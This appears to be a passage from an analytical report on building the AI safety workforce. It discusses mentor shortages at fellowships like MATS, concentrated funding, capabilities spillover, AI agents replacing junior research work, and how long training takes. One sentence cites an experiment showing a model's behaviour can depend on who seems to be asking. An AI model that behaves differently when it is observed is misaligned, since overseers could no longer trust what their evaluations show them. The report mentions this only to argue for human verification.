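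A field that depends on a few exceptional people may need to try out many people to find them. With the same amount of supervision, it could assess more people through shorter trials than by giving everyone two years of training and a permanent job. An employer that already knows an established researcher's work can make an offer without a trial.

### Too few supervisors

Hiring managers told MATS Research that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, which limits how many juniors an organization can hire. Air traffic control has the same constraint.

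Kane's claim that fellowships reject more than 95% of qualified applicants for lack of mentors is too strong, at least for MATS. MATS made 120 offers, so rejecting more than 95% of qualified applicants would require more than 2,400 of them, but only 2,200 people applied. If the 600 who reached the final stage were the qualified ones, MATS rejected about 80% of them.

MATS has not always been short of willing mentors either. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have only 80 places. More recently it has had about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Some of the 87 applicants were presumably not good enough, but their requests show that a lack of mentors was not the only limit on the programme's size.

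These figures are compatible with what the hiring managers said. A researcher may be happy to spend a few hours a week on a fellow for three months but unable to take responsibility for a new employee for two years. The shortage of supervisors would then mainly affect people after the fellowship, when they look for permanent jobs. Some large organizations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

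Supervision may also be easier to expand than the number of senior researchers suggests. A research manager can help someone plan a project, keep to a schedule and deal with problems, while a senior researcher advises on the science. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) argues that experienced project managers and executive coaches can do the research manager's job well without being great researchers. The Epidemic Intelligence Service is a partial precedent, since an officer's day-to-day host and the specialist at headquarters can be different people. But a coach can't take over judging whether the research is worth doing.

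### Demand from a few funders and companies

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that one funder, Coefficient Giving, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. The estimate excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, but that money also comes from only a few organizations. If one large funder changes its priorities, many jobs could disappear at once.

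American physics is a warning for AI safety, because job openings fell sharply when the government cut research funding. Cybersecurity has been safer from such a drop, because banks, hospitals and shops all need protection and are unlikely to all cut their budgets for the same reason.

Demand for AI safety work may come to depend on a wider range of sources. Laws can require audits regardless of foundations' priorities. Miles Brundage, who founded the audit institute AVERI after leading policy research at OpenAI, told Fortune in January 2026 that several mechanisms could push AI companies to hire auditors. Pressure could come from insurers and investors, among others. Operational roles would benefit most, since insurers have an obvious reason to pay for inspections and much less reason to pay for basic research.

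There may also be more donors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expected Anthropic's stock market flotation, which took place in November 2026, to bring in more money than the field could readily manage. But if much of that money comes from people who hold Anthropic shares, AI safety funding will depend partly on an AI company's share price. Funders also need enough grantmakers to distribute the money, but this bottleneck can ease quite quickly. Coefficient Giving tripled its technical grantmaking team in a year, and Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from four grantmakers to ten.

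### Skills that can make AI more powerful

People who learn to train and test language models for safety research can also help AI companies build stronger models, and those companies may pay much more than safety research does. Training contact tracers carries less of this risk, because their skills are of little use for spreading a virus. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, though one of them combined it with alignment. The number is small, but the survey could not count alumni who had left the field and never replied.

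Nuclear regulation is the closest precedent, since the industry hires the same experts as the regulator. An engineer who leaves the regulator for a power company may still make the company's reactors safer. The same could be true of a safety researcher who joins an AI company, and some of the most important safety work is possible only there because outsiders lack access to the models. But more good AI researchers could also speed up AI progress, leaving less time for safety research, whereas having more good nuclear engineers doesn't in itself make a country's reactors more dangerous.

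Fellows who move to AI companies might have gone there anyway. If so, a safety fellowship may have made them more careful without speeding up AI development. To find out, researchers would need to know what similar people did without a fellowship. In the meantime, programmes could favour skills that are more useful for safety than for building models, such as auditing and incident investigation. That is harder in technical research, where employers often want people who can run experiments on large models.

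### AI systems that do the research

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which drew on 31 interviews, reported that in 2024 AI companies most urgently wanted experienced iterators to clear a backlog of experiments. By late 2025, AI agents were doing more of that work. Some company teams told MATS Research that the way they worked had completely changed in three years. Organizations expected to need fewer junior staff for technical tasks within two to five years.

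They also said that senior engineers used AI tools far better than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite. If that continues, AI will make senior engineers, who are already scarce, more productive and reduce the need for juniors, who are plentiful. These impressions come from people at no more than 23 organizations, and Teichman, who interviewed them, said nobody had formally checked how well the 2024 predictions had held up.

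The closest precedent is the FBI's translation software, which did not replace its most skilled linguists. The FBI could check a machine translation against a human one, but a safety researcher who uses one AI system to test another may be relying on the kind of system whose reliability is in doubt. Transluce's experiment shows that a model's behaviour can depend on who seems to be asking. The field therefore still needs people who can check the results themselves.

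It is less clear how many researchers AI safety will need. If AI removes the backlog of experiments, a small group of senior researchers might do what once required hundreds of people. But better tools can also make each additional researcher more valuable, as RAND argued about security specialists. If experiments become easier to run, that would favour people with good ideas about what to test.

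If employers stop hiring juniors in the meantime, they could later run short of senior researchers, unless AI improves so much that the field no longer needs them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission risked a similar shortage of experienced staff.

### Less time than it takes to train someone

A doctoral student who starts in 2027 may not finish until 2033. Employers expect AI to change research jobs within two to five years, before that student would graduate, and some people in the field fear that the most dangerous period will also be over by then. The Sputnik expansion took thirteen years to produce its largest class of physicists, whereas the Manhattan Project could recruit leading scientists who were already trained.

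The value of long training depends on how certain we are about when AI will take over a researcher's work. Suppose it is equally likely to happen in three years or in fifteen. The table shows how long each recruit could work after qualifying.

| Recruit | Time to qualify | Change in 3 years | Change in 15 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert from a related field | 6 months | 2.5 years | 14.5 years | 8.5 years |
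| Graduate trained on the job | 2 years | 1 year | 13 years | 7 years |
| New doctoral student | 6 years | 0 years | 9 years | 4.5 years |

Conversion is the best option in both cases. Someone who is unsure of the deadline still has a reason to fund some doctoral students as well, but someone who is confident that only three years remain has a reason to do so only if the students can contribute while they train. Many can, since doctoral students in machine learning often publish useful work well before they finish.

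The table leaves out quality and cost. An expert who moves into the field may be expensive or lack research taste, and a doctorate may be the best way to develop that taste. The table also treats the change as the end of a researcher's usefulness, but people may still have to oversee AI systems and investigate their failures. Operational staff have an advantage because an experienced security engineer or inspector may need only months to become useful and can do other work if the forecast is wrong.
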